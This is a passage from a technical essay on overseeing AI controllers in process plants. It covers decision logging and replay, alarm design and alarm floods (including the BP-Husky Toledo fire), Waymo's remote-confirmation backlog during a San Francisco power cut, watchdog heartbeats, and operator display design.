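| Inputs exactly as the controller received them | The controller used an old reading because a new one was missing, and the historian holds a different number |
| Proposed and applied actions | The AI asked for a setpoint of 95% and a cap reduced it to 60%, which looks like a moderate choice |
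| Limits in force | Nobody can tell whether a command was within the limits that applied that day |
| Model version | An engineer tests a newer version, which behaves differently |
| Internal memory and random seed | The engineer cannot reproduce a decision that depended on either |
| Operator interventions | A person's manual change looks like the AI's decision |
| The AI's own identity | The AI writes through an operator's account, and the log attributes its actions to that person |

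Anyone checking Google's cooling controller would have needed at least its inputs, model version and random seed. On the DIII-D tokamak, a record of the heating delivered would not by itself show that the AI had commanded too much. At Yokkaichi, a log of model versions would show which one was running on a given day.

The AI's identity is the easiest item to record correctly, since the company only has to give the controller its own account. That account should have no permission to alter the log.

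### Replaying a decision

With all of these items, an engineer can run a past decision again. A learned policy with an internal memory computes

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, h_t, \xi_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = g_\theta(x_t, h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the proposed action, $x_t$ the inputs, $h_t$ the memory, $\xi_t$ the random numbers and $\theta$ the weights of the version in use. The engineer loads that version, restores the memory and the random seed, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the result with the logged proposal. If they differ, then the log is incomplete or the controller was not running the software that the company thought it was.

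Once the replay matches, the engineer can change its inputs. If the tank's controller opened the valve to 70% when the level sensor read 46%, the engineer can substitute a reading of 50% and see whether the controller still opens the valve to 70%. This cannot explain the decision the way the PI formula does, but it can show whether one suspicious reading was responsible.

Compressed data isn't accurate enough for this purpose. If a controller chooses among 100,000 combinations, an error of half a percentage point in one reading can change which one it picks. If the policy has a memory, an error in one input can also affect every later decision. The log therefore needs an occasional copy of the memory and every input since that copy.

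Some things remain out of reach even with a perfect log:

- Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits of a result. This rarely matters, but it can decide between two actions with nearly equal scores.
- If the original command went out late because the computer was busy, the replay will miss the delay unless the log has separate times for the input, the decision and the command.
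- The plant itself cannot be run again. An engineer can find out what the controller would have done with a different reading, but needs a simulator to estimate how the tank would have responded, and the answer is only as good as the simulator.

### Storage and triggered capture

A complete log of a slow controller takes up little space. Google's cooling controller had 50 inputs and 12 outputs and made 288 decisions a day. Storing the inputs and both versions of each output at 4 bytes per number takes about 85 kilobytes a day. Saving the controller's ten networks daily, at roughly 800,000 weights each, adds about 32 megabytes a day, or 12 gigabytes a year. A company has no good reason to compress or discard a log this small.

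Fast measurements, such as the vibration of a turbine or the current in a motor, are another matter. With 100 channels at 10 kHz and 4 bytes per reading,

$$100 \times 10{,}000 \times 4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 346 \text{ GB per day}$$

which comes to about 126 terabytes a year for one machine. A plant could afford to keep this for some of its equipment but probably not for all of it.

The usual compromise is triggered capture. The recorder measures at full speed but keeps only the last few seconds, continually overwriting older data. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the recorder saves those seconds and keeps recording for a set time. A ten-second capture from the same 100 channels takes 40 megabytes, so a hundred captures a day would need 4 gigabytes.

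But this method depends on somebody choosing the right triggers. An AI controller that moves the tank's setpoint to 75% for no good reason crosses no threshold, and neither does a heat exchanger that fouls over six weeks. If the trigger is too sensitive, the recorder fills up with ordinary events. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper by the industry associations OICA and CLEPA, raises this objection to saving data whenever a lorry brakes suddenly, and calls several other proposed triggers unreliable signs of a crash.

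The saved record may also start too late. A two-second record would have covered less than 3% of the 78-second voltage climb before the Iberian blackout, which is a good reason to require a slower continuous record as well, as NERC does. For an AI controller, the company can add triggers that don't depend on the process readings, so that a record is also saved when a cap changes a command, an input is missing, an operator takes over, or the system switches to the fallback controller.

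### Using the record during the event

Existing recorder rules serve investigators and set deadlines accordingly. Under the NERC standard, a plant owner has 15 days to hand over data after a request. An owner who discovers a broken recorder has 90 days to repair it or submit a repair plan.

Archives can also lag behind the process. In GE's *Archive Compression Example*, the historian does not store the newest value until another one arrives, however large the change. A program that monitors the controller in real time should therefore read the incoming values instead of querying the archive.

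An operator can still use parts of the log within seconds. During the Yokkaichi trial, an operator might have wanted to know whether the AI or a colleague had moved a valve, whether a limit had changed the command, and whether every input was fresh. A log with the items listed above can show all three. Draft guidance for automated vehicles separates the data in a similar way. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a provision under which the vehicle's own display can show when the system was switched on and off, while the rest of the data is available through an electronic interface.

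The operator still can't tell from those answers whether the AI had a good reason to move the valve. Replay can help, but somebody has to fetch the right version, run it and interpret the result. On the slow tank, where the level takes an hour to reach the alarm, an on-call engineer could perhaps do this in time if the company had prepared the tools and practised with them. The fast tank overflows in five minutes, so the replay would have to wait until afterwards.

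## Alarm design for processes run by AI

A log helps during an event only if something prompts the operator to look at it. In most control rooms, that prompt is an alarm, which interrupts whatever the operator is doing. Because interruptions take up attention, the main rule of alarm design is that an alarm must require a timely response. If no action is needed, or the operator could not act in time, the information should be presented another way.

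### What qualifies as an alarm

Control systems make this rule easy to break. Hollifield notes in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that an engineer can typically switch on about a dozen types of alarm for one temperature sensor by ticking boxes. Many of the resulting alarms only report a status, such as a pump having started.

Three documents explain how to apply the rule. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), usually called ISA-18.2, is the American standard. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), or IEC 62682, is the international standard, and its committee adapted the first edition from the American text. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), or EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide from an association of companies that own and run industrial plants.

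EEMUA's guide distinguishes alarms from alerts, events and prompts. In the earlier examples, a tank level of 80% is an alarm. A steam valve that opens a little further each week as a heat exchanger fouls is better as an alert to the maintenance team. A pump starting normally is an event for the log, and a request to approve a setpoint above 60% is a prompt.

### Designing one alarm

The company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm and how to set priorities. A team then checks every alarm against it, a step called rationalization. For each alarm, the team records the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the corrective action and the time available to respond.

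On the slow tank, the alarm is justified because the operator has 20 minutes to respond before the interlock acts. On the fast tank, an alarm would interrupt the operator without leaving time to prevent anything, so the plant has to rely on the interlock alone. The operator may still need an alarm after the interlock acts, but that alarm's record would list a different response, such as finding out why the tank overfilled.

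Priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon it will happen. A company might use a table like this invented one:

| Time available | Product out of specification | Unit shuts down | Injury or large release |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 min | Low | Low | Medium |
| 10–30 min | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than 10 min | Medium | High | High |

The slow tank's level alarm gets medium priority if the interlock would shut down the unit that feeds the tank. For alarms in the bottom right corner, the company should also ask whether it can rely on an operator at all.

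Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, three engineers at the chemical company Solvay, describe applying ISA-18.2 to a plant in Pasadena, Texas. Most alarms there had the highest priority, "critical", by default, whereas ISA-18.2 recommends giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Old alarms filled three or four pages of the operators' screens, and the alarm horn had been off since the plant was commissioned. Essential equipment sometimes stopped without anyone noticing. Rationalization cut the alarm load by 84%, left only 10 to 12 alarms active at a time and let the plant turn the horn back on.

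The team went through about 9,000 alarms in six months, meeting twice a month for at most five and a half hours each time. That allowed at most about 26 seconds of meeting time per alarm, so the engineers presumably handled similar alarms in batches or did much of the work between meetings. Handling alarms in batches makes sense for a hundred identical pumps but is riskier for an AI controller, because each of its failures can need a different response.

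### Deadband, delay, shelving and suppression

Even a justified alarm becomes a nuisance if it keeps repeating, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the tank's level hovers around its 80% alarm limit, and the control system reads it every 10 seconds for two minutes:

79.8, 80.1, 79.9, 80.2, 79.7, 80.1, 79.9, 80.3, 79.8, 80.2, 79.6, 80.1

The level rises above 80% six times, so the alarm sounds six times. At that rate it would sound 30 times in ten minutes, even though the level has barely moved.

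With a deadband, the alarm clears at a lower level than the one at which it sounds. An on-delay postpones sounding the alarm, and an off-delay postpones clearing it.

| Setting | Alarms in two minutes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | The operator stops paying attention |
| Deadband of 1 point (clears below 79%) | 1 | If the level falls to 79.2% and then climbs to 85%, the alarm does not sound again |
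| On-delay of 30 seconds | 0 | The alarm for a real rise sounds 30 seconds late |
| Off-delay of 30 seconds | 1 | The alarm stays active for 30 seconds after the level recovers |

During the 30-second on-delay, the level rises only a quarter of a point in the slow tank but five points in the fast tank, which is half the distance to the interlock.

These small settings can remove a large share of a plant's alarms. Hollifield's employer, which sells alarm-management services, found that chattering alarms made up 52% of all alarms in 15 power plant projects. In another data set, two alarms together sounded about 48,000 times in 30 days, or more than once a minute.

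Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a limited time, after which the system restores it. This is useful when a technician is already fixing the fault, but the hidden alarm won't remind the operator if the situation gets worse.

Suppression by plant state hides alarms that make no sense in the plant's current condition. At Pasadena, the alarm for low pressure at a pump's outlet now works only while the pump is running. This suits an AI controller that often starts and stops pumps, but it can hide a real failure. If the pump trips, its status changes to "stopped" and the system suppresses the low-pressure alarm. The plant therefore needs another alarm that sounds when the controller has commanded the pump to run but the pump's status is "stopped".

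### How many alarms an operator can handle

Standards and guides also set limits on the number of alarms. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), collects several of these limits. The lowest two figures below come from Hollifield's account of ISA-18.2.

| Alarms per ten minutes, for one operator | Assessment |
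|---|---|
| 1 (about 150 a day) | Likely to be acceptable |
| 2 (about 300 a day) | The most an operator can manage over the long run |
| More than 10 | Alarm flood |
| 20–100 after a major upset | "Hard to cope with" (EEMUA) |
| More than 100 after a major upset | Very likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system (EEMUA) |

The threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes is less precise than it looks. CSB quotes it from the ASM Consortium, an industry group that studies abnormal situations. The group presents it as the most that people can analyse and react to. Hollifield supports the rate targets by reasoning about how long each response takes, not with an experiment. Restarting a stopped pump is quick, so an operator can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. But a high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets has many possible causes, and Hollifield thinks an operator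 might manage only a few alarms like that in an hour.

Ten alarms in ten minutes is a reasonable warning threshold when the alarms are simple, but far too high when they need diagnosis. Alarms about an AI controller often will. If each takes an operator ten minutes to diagnose, two at once are too many.

Average alarm rates can hide floods. Hollifield gives the example of a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, comfortably within the target, but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. Operators probably missed 182 of these alarms, counting only those beyond ten in each ten minutes.

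ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. As the CSB points out, 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator faced a flood for most of a shift.

### Milford Haven and Toledo

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, on a July 1994 accident in Wales, found that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a control valve as open when it was shut. An AI controller reading the same signal would also have registered the valve as open.

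The fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 followed a longer flood of alarms. That morning, a leak and an emergency shutdown on one unit disrupted others. At 5:41 p.m., as a drum overfilled, a control-room operator opened a valve that sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, to another part of the refinery. The naphtha filled a tower there and overflowed into the drum that supplies fuel gas to the furnaces and boilers. Two employees, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, released liquid from the fuel gas drum onto the ground. A vapour cloud formed and ignited at 6:46 p.m., killing both men.

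Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console for that area, which one person normally staffed, received 3,712 alarms. They averaged about 52 every ten minutes across all its operators and peaked at 281 in ten minutes, or about one every two seconds.

The alarms included the information the operators needed. The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., but an operator did not radio colleagues outside until 6:17, after a second, higher alarm. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes. The most frequent alarm that evening indicated a high flow into the drum from the unit where the naphtha had gone. At 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the naphtha valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m.

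An operator had also shelved two high-level alarms on the tower as it filled. The system allowed this, and it let operators shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours.

CSB concluded that more use of deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha. Better settings would have helped, but the report's figures suggest that they would not have been enough. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., 203 different alarms sounded a total of 765 times, and six of them accounted for 47.2% of that total. Removing those six would have left about 54 soundings every ten minutes. Even if each of the 203 alarms had sounded only once, the rate would have been 27 every ten minutes, nearly three times the flood threshold.

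To get below the threshold, the refinery would have had to suppress whole groups of alarms or shut the process down earlier. It could also have relied less on alarms. Staff had identified a safeguard that would close the naphtha valve when the level got too high, but the company had not installed it.

There was little warning in the monthly statistics. In January and February 2022, fewer than 0.4% of ten-minute periods had more than ten alarms, compared with nearly 69% on the day of the fire.

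Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the refinery, issued a new alarm philosophy in June 2023 that included suppressing groups of alarms after a major event. CSB found that the philosophy still lacked targets for a single alarm flood. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company then adopted EEMUA's limits for upsets, began measuring floods daily as well as monthly, and created a process for its control team to review consoles that exceed a set alarm rate. It also rationalized its alarms. CSB accepted these actions in December 2024, based on information from the company.

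The American standard is changing more slowly. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that ISA intended to add targets for single alarm floods and had given a timetable. The recommendation was still open in May 2025.

### Grouping alarms with machine learning

One fault can set off dozens of different alarms, so companies have reason to group them. Engineers can define the groups by hand, as Toledo's new philosophy allows, so that several related sensors produce one common alarm. Machine learning can also be used to find such groups in past records.

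The simplest methods count how often two alarms occur together. If *A* is the set of ten-minute periods in which the first alarm sounded and *B* the set for the second, their similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one alarm sounded in 40 periods, the other in 50, and both in 36. Then *J* = 36/54, or about 0.67, and a program might put the two in the same group. Other methods use the order of the alarms to compare the flood in progress with earlier ones, then show the operator the closest match, ideally with a note of what caused it.

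Toledo is a useful test of both ideas. Naphtha had backed up through the same pipe into the same drum in 2019, and the company had not effectively communicated this to its control-room operators. A program that recognised the similarity could have shown them where the liquid was coming from. But the 2019 event began differently, with a loss of steam in cold weather, so the early alarms in the two events probably would not have matched well.

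A well-run plant also has few alarm floods to learn from. The percentages for January and February 2022 amount to only about 20 ten-minute periods in total. A method trained on so few cases will mostly learn which alarms accompany routine disturbances. Engineers could create more examples in a simulator, but a simulator produces only the faults that somebody thought to include.

Hiding the wrong alarm is worse than leaving a duplicate on the screen. A program that treated frequently repeated alarms as nuisances might have hidden the high-flow alarm at Toledo, which was the best clue. It makes sense to use machine learning first to propose alarm groups that engineers review during rationalization. A program that groups alarms live should leave the original list available and never hide an alarm that the company counts as a safeguard. Before giving the program more authority, a company should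 test it on alarm floods left out of its training data and measure whether operators find the cause sooner, not just how many alarms disappear.

### Alarms about the AI controller

An AI controller that runs a process close to a limit to save energy can repeatedly set off the existing alarm at that limit during normal operation. Retraining the controller may also move the process closer to the limit, so an alarm can start to chatter even though nobody has changed its settings. The company should review alarm limits whenever it installs or retrains a controller.

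Ordinary alarms also miss problems that the controller is compensating for, such as the fouled heat exchanger, so some new alarms need to cover the controller itself. The same rule applies to these alarms, so most unusual conditions in the controller should not automatically trigger one.

| Condition | When it needs an alarm | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Output at its limit | The valve is fully open and the level is still falling | The valve is fully open for a few minutes during a planned start-up |
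| Active constraint | A limit is blocking a correction that the process needs | The controller is running against a limit to save energy, as intended |
| Input outside the training range | The operator has to check the reading or take control | The input has little effect and the controller can ignore it |
| Fallback engaged | The fallback controller needs help, such as a lower production rate | The fallback controller can run safely until an engineer arrives |
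| Communication lost | The equipment is holding an old command that may soon be wrong | A backup link has already taken over |

The conditions in the right-hand column still belong in the log, and some justify alerting an engineer, but none justify interrupting an operator.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), written for grid operators, lists several forms of bad input: data outside a set range, data that has not updated within a set time, and values that a person has entered by hand to override the measurement. An AI controller can use the same three checks. It also needs a check against the range of its training data, because a possible reading can still be new to the controller. If the coldest day in the training data was −5°C, a correct reading of −12°C should raise a flag. Checking inputs one at a time can miss unfamiliar combinations of ordinary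 values, which require statistical methods to detect.

Here is a complete record for one such alarm on the slow tank. The numbers are invented, but the fields are the ones a team would fill in during rationalization.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | "Tank level reading out of date: AI control suspended" |
| Condition | The newest level reading is more than 60 seconds old (readings normally arrive every 10 seconds) |
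| Likely causes | Failed level sensor, broken network link, stopped data server |
| Automatic action | The control system holds the inlet valve at its last position |
| Consequence of no response | The level drifts as demand changes, and the 80% alarm may stay silent because it uses the same reading. The interlock, which has its own sensor, closes the inlet at 90% and shuts down the unit that feeds the tank |
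| Operator's response | Read the level from the interlock's sensor, set the valve by hand to hold the level steady, and call a technician |
| Time available | 59 minutes: 60 for the level to rise from 60% to 90% at 0.5 points a minute, less one for detection |
| Time needed | 13 minutes |
| Priority | Low |
| Off-delay | The alarm clears after five minutes of fresh readings, so a faulty link doesn't cause chattering |
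| Suppression | Off when the tank is out of service, or when an alarm for the whole network link is already active |
| Shelving | At most 30 minutes, and only after the operator has taken manual control |
| Review | After any retraining, or any change to the controller's limits or the tank's sensors |

Filling in the record shows that a conventional fallback controller could not take over here, because it would use the same missing reading. The team might give the fallback controller a second sensor, and the alarm could then become an alert.

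Without the suppression entry, one broken network link could set off most of the alarms in the previous table. Within a few seconds, the controller would lose its inputs, the fallback controller would engage, and an output might reach its limit. The operator needs one alarm that identifies the broken link.

### Requests for confirmation: Waymo in San Francisco

An AI system that asks a person to confirm its decisions can produce a flood of requests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer.

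According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests to the remote workers rose sharply, and the workers fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

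Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. in a filing with California's utilities regulator. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Not every stop involved a dark signal. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably counted stops as cars. It also reported 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which matches the remaining 4%.

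The cars caused traffic jams, and at least three hindered emergency services. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and firefighters heading to two fires were blocked. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent long periods on hold, an official says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause a long wait. If requests arrive at a rate λ, and *s* workers each answer μ requests a minute, the backlog after *t* minutes is

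$$B(t) = (\lambda - s\mu)\,t$$

as long as requests arrive faster than the workers can answer them. With invented numbers, ten workers who each answer two requests a minute can handle 20. If 26 arrive each minute, 120 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the next one in line will wait six minutes. The real situation can get worse faster than this, because stopped cars cause congestion, and congestion can produce more requests. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how close to its limit the system normally runs.

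Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Smith similarly speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. Smith also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which workers answered requests could matter.

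Each request was probably sensible on its own, but one power cut led hundreds of cars to send the same request within a short time. Rationalization can also miss this problem, because it checks alarms one at a time and the problem depends on how many sound together. A company with 20 AI controllers that each need approval to raise a setpoint could face the same problem on the first very cold morning of the winter.

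Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company described a triage system for operational problems and more training for hotline staff.

Marking the region seems the most useful change, since one person's answer can then replace separate requests from hundreds of cars. But cars will also cross more dark intersections without a person checking. Waymo introduced the confirmations early on, out of caution, and now considers them poorly matched to its scale. Its 7,000 crossings give that view some support, although the company hasn't said how many involved a confirmation.

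A plant that uses confirmation requests needs a default action for the controller when nobody answers. A heating controller can usually keep its present setpoint until the request expires. A car in an intersection has no easy default, because stopping there is hazardous. Designers should also test the requests under a disturbance that causes every controller to send one at once.

### When the alarm system itself stops

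A failed alarm system can be harder to notice than a flood of alarms. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working without its operators realising. IT World Canada says the program gave operators visual and audible indications of events on their system. It failed at about 2:14 p.m., according to BTW Media. The grid stayed within its operating limits until shortly before 3:05, so for most of an hour the operators would have expected silence even from a working alarm system. When power lines began to fail, no alarms warned them. The blackout that followed spread across much of the north-eastern United States and parts of Canada.

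The alarm failure did not cause the blackout alone. A US-Canadian task force wrote in its interim report that the failure "may have contributed significantly". NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided and failed to do. This is fair, because any program will eventually stop and a company can decide beforehand how its operators will find out. Another failure that day also raised no alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* recounts that a technician serviced equipment that was supposed to update data every five minutes, did not restore it properly and went to lunch.

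The usual protection is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. A separate device, called a watchdog, restarts a timer at each heartbeat and alerts the operator if the timer runs out. If the alarm program sends a heartbeat every five seconds and the timer runs for 15, the operator learns of a failure within 15 seconds of the last heartbeat. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* now requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when the alarm processor fails. Under NERC's guidance, the monitor must keep working if the alarm processor stalls, which a watchdog on the same computer could fail to do.

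If the heartbeat is always the number 1, a frozen network link may keep showing a 1 long after the program has stopped. A number that increases each time avoids this. A program can also keep sending heartbeats while the part that processes alarms is stuck. To catch that, the company can feed in a harmless test alarm every few minutes and check that it appears on the operator's screen.

AI controllers need the same protection. When one stops, its last command stays in place and the valve doesn't move, so it can seem to be holding the process steady. Google's cooling controller made a decision every five minutes, so an operator could learn very little from an unchanged setpoint for at least that long. A useful heartbeat would include the time of the controller's last completed decision and the age of its oldest input. The watchdog could then raise an alarm if the controller missed a decision,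 even if its computer and network were still working.

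## Displays that show what the controller is doing

A heartbeat signal shows that an AI controller is still running, but the operator has to look at a screen to judge whether it is acting sensibly. Many control-room screens are drawings of pipes and vessels with a number beside each instrument. These drawings leave out much of what the operator needs to audit the controller.

### What the operator needs to see

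Suppose the level in the slow tank is 58% and rising. Whether that is a problem depends on several things besides the level.

| Information | Example on the tank | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has authority | AI in control since 14:05 | The operator waits for the AI to act, but a colleague has switched the valve to manual |
| Aim | Setpoint 60%, raised from 50% at 14:05 | A deliberate rise looks like a fault |
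| Margin to each limit | 22 points below the alarm, 32 below the interlock | The operator has to remember the limits and subtract |
| Effort | Inlet valve 92% open | The controller has almost no capacity left, and nobody notices |
| Next move | Valve closes to 40% over the next 15 minutes | The operator steps in to make a correction that the AI was about to make |

The control system already holds the information in the first four rows, so displaying it is mostly a matter of screen design. Information about the next move has to come from the controller, and some controllers can't provide it.

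### Numbers, normal ranges and trends

If a screen shows only "58.0", the operator has to remember what is normal for that tank and what the reading was a few minutes ago. A vertical bar marked with the setpoint, normal range and alarm limits shows whether the reading is normal, and a trend line shows how it has changed.

Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues tested this idea on 18 professional refinery operators in *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays* (2010). They compared two overview screens that covered the same measurements. One was a conventional drawing with numbers, and the other used shapes to show each value against its limits and how quickly it was changing. The operators watched recordings of simulated upsets and called out every change they noticed, such as a reading leaving its normal range. At the same time, they matched flags on another screen, a task that stood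 in for their other work.

The operators caught 28.8% of the changes with the shapes and 11.9% with the numbers. When the researchers paused the recording and asked about the state of particular readings, accuracy was 62.8% with the shapes and 56.4% with the numbers. The operators matched about as many flags with either screen, so they didn't gain awareness by neglecting the flag-matching task.

The new screen also had a different layout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shapes from that of the layout, although the operators credited the shapes. The ASM Consortium, which promotes this kind of display, paid for the work. The advantage was smaller in complicated upsets, perhaps because so many shapes changed at once. Even with the new screen, busy operators missed about 70% of the changes, so a good overview can't replace alarms and interlocks.

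### Time to a limit

A margin is more useful when the operator knows how quickly it is shrinking. If *y* is the reading and *L* the limit, the time left is

$$t_{\text{limit}} = \frac{L - y}{dy/dt}$$

If the tank level is 70% and rising 2 points a minute, and the interlock trips at 90%, the countdown shows 20 / 2 = 10 minutes. The operator needs 13 minutes to respond, so they probably won't finish in time. A good display would show the time needed beside the time left.

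Measuring the slope is the difficult part. Suppose each level reading can be wrong by 0.2 points in either direction. Two readings taken 10 seconds apart should differ by 0.33 points, but their errors can change that difference by up to 0.4 points.

| Slope measured over | Slope the display might calculate | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −0.4 to 4.4 points a minute | From 4.5 minutes to no countdown at all |
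| 2 minutes | 1.8 to 2.2 points a minute | 9.1 to 11.1 minutes |

The longer window steadies the countdown but makes it slow to react. If the valve opened further a minute ago and the rise went from 2 to 6 points a minute, the two-minute average is 4. With the level at 70%, the display shows five minutes when only three minutes and 20 seconds remain.

Even a perfect slope describes only the present. If the level is rising at 2 points a minute and the rate grows by 0.5 points a minute every minute, the time to the interlock satisfies

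$$20 = 2t + 0.25t^2$$

which gives 5.8 minutes instead of 10.

The controller's own actions can also make the countdown misleading. If an AI controller is going to stop the rise at 75%, the display still shows a countdown, which worries operators needlessly. With the fouled heat exchanger, no countdown appears, because the controller holds the outlet at 80°C and the slope is zero. The display can apply the same calculation to the steam valve instead. After four weeks the valve is 80% open and opening by 7.5 points a week, so at that rate it will be fully open in 20 / 7.5 = 2.7 weeks, or about 19 days. When a controller compensates well, the time until an actuator reaches its limit is often the better warning.

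Countdowns have had mixed results with people. *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information* (Trujillo, 1998) reports a NASA flight simulator experiment in which 12 airline pilots received either ordinary alerts, a message that a reading was moving abnormally, or a countdown to the alert. Average workload ratings on a 100-point scale were 28 with ordinary alerts, 43 with the message and 40 with the countdown. With four pilots in each group, the difference between the countdown and ordinary alerts was not statistically significant. The paper also cites evidence that pilots with predictions opened checklists and diverted earlier, so part of the extra workload may have been useful work done sooner. However, every prediction in the experiment was correct, which can't be guaranteed in a real plant.

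In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues asked 61 chemical engineering students to diagnose faults on a simulated distillation unit, with and without a panel showing alarms that were about to occur. The panel gave an average of 28 seconds' notice. Students who had it took 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis, compared with 144 without it, but they were no more accurate. Among the 20 lowest scorers, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose this group after seeing the scores, so the drop is only weak evidence of a real effect. The effect is plausible, though, because a countdown to an alarm doesn't identify the cause of the fault, and someone who misunderstands the process can reach the wrong answer sooner.

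### Restrained overview screens

The main American standard for operator screens is ISA-101, which ISA approved in July 2015. ISA's *HMI Usability and Performance* (2019) says the standard is meant to help users "detect, diagnose, and properly respond to abnormal situations". ("HMI" stands for human-machine interface.) Processing Magazine's *Bridging the gap between automation and operator awareness in the process industries* describes the practice as a hierarchy of screens with quick navigation between them, and colours and shapes that highlight critical information. An operator might start with an overview of the whole console, then move to an area, a piece of equipment and finally the details of one loop.

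The overview is mostly grey. On older screens, running pumps might be green and different pipes might have different colours, which makes a red alarm harder to notice. *The key to operator effectiveness*, from the control-system maker ABB, recommends reserving colour for alarms and abnormal situations.

An AI controller makes it harder to decide what a display should mark as abnormal. If a level bar turns yellow within two points of a limit, a controller that saves energy by running there will keep it yellow all day. Engineers could instead have the bar change colour when the reading leaves the band the controller is supposed to hold, or when the controller's actuator is nearly out of travel.

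Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes the best-known evidence for redesigned screens, a 2004 study of 21 professional operators at a North American ethylene plant. Ten operators used an older style of screen, and 11 used one based on the ASM Consortium's research. Both groups faced matching upsets on training simulators.

| Measure | Older screens | Redesigned screens |
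|---|---|---|
| Problem noticed before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Upset handled successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Average time to deal with it | 18.1 min | 10.6 min |

These are large differences, but the screens may not explain all of them. The operators came from two units at the site and used the screens they already knew, so differences between the units or their crews could have contributed. The redesign also made many changes at once, including permanent trends, several windows on each screen and links from alarms to the relevant display. The article's author worked for a consultancy that has developed displays with the consortium. Honeywell's *Incident Avoidance Through Advanced Monitoring* (2005) says the case study's objective was to "illustrate the potential impact" of the consortium's ideas.

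The industry still relies heavily on this one comparison. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, reprinted its figures more than 20 years later. ABB's claim that operators are five times more likely to notice trouble before an alarm probably comes from the same two figures, 48% and 10%.

### Showing the mass balance

Ecological interface design starts from the physical laws that the process has to obey and draws them on the screen. The tank obeys a mass balance, in which liquid that flows in and doesn't flow out has to raise the level:

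$$\text{rate of level change} = \frac{\text{inflow} - \text{outflow}}{\text{tank volume}}$$

Suppose the tank holds 100 cubic metres, so that one cubic metre is one percentage point. With 5 cubic metres a minute coming in and 3 going out, the level should rise by 2 points a minute. The display could draw the two flows as bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows match and tilts when they don't. If the line tilts to show a rise but the measured level stays flat, 2 cubic metres a minute are unaccounted for, and the tank may be leaking or a sensor may be wrong.

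This is useful with an AI controller because the operator doesn't need to know how the controller chose the valve position. The balance has to hold whatever the policy does, and nobody has to predict the particular fault. However, the balance won't show whether the AI's setpoint is sensible.

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays with six licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a boiling water reactor. The study compared these displays with a computerised copy of the plant's original panels and an improved version of that copy. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of the six scenarios. The ecological displays had a clear advantage only for faults outside the procedures, and only in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm, after which the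 choice of display made little difference.

That benefit is narrow, but it comes where operators most need help with a real-time audit. It is also based on very little data, since each crew used each display for only one scenario of each type.

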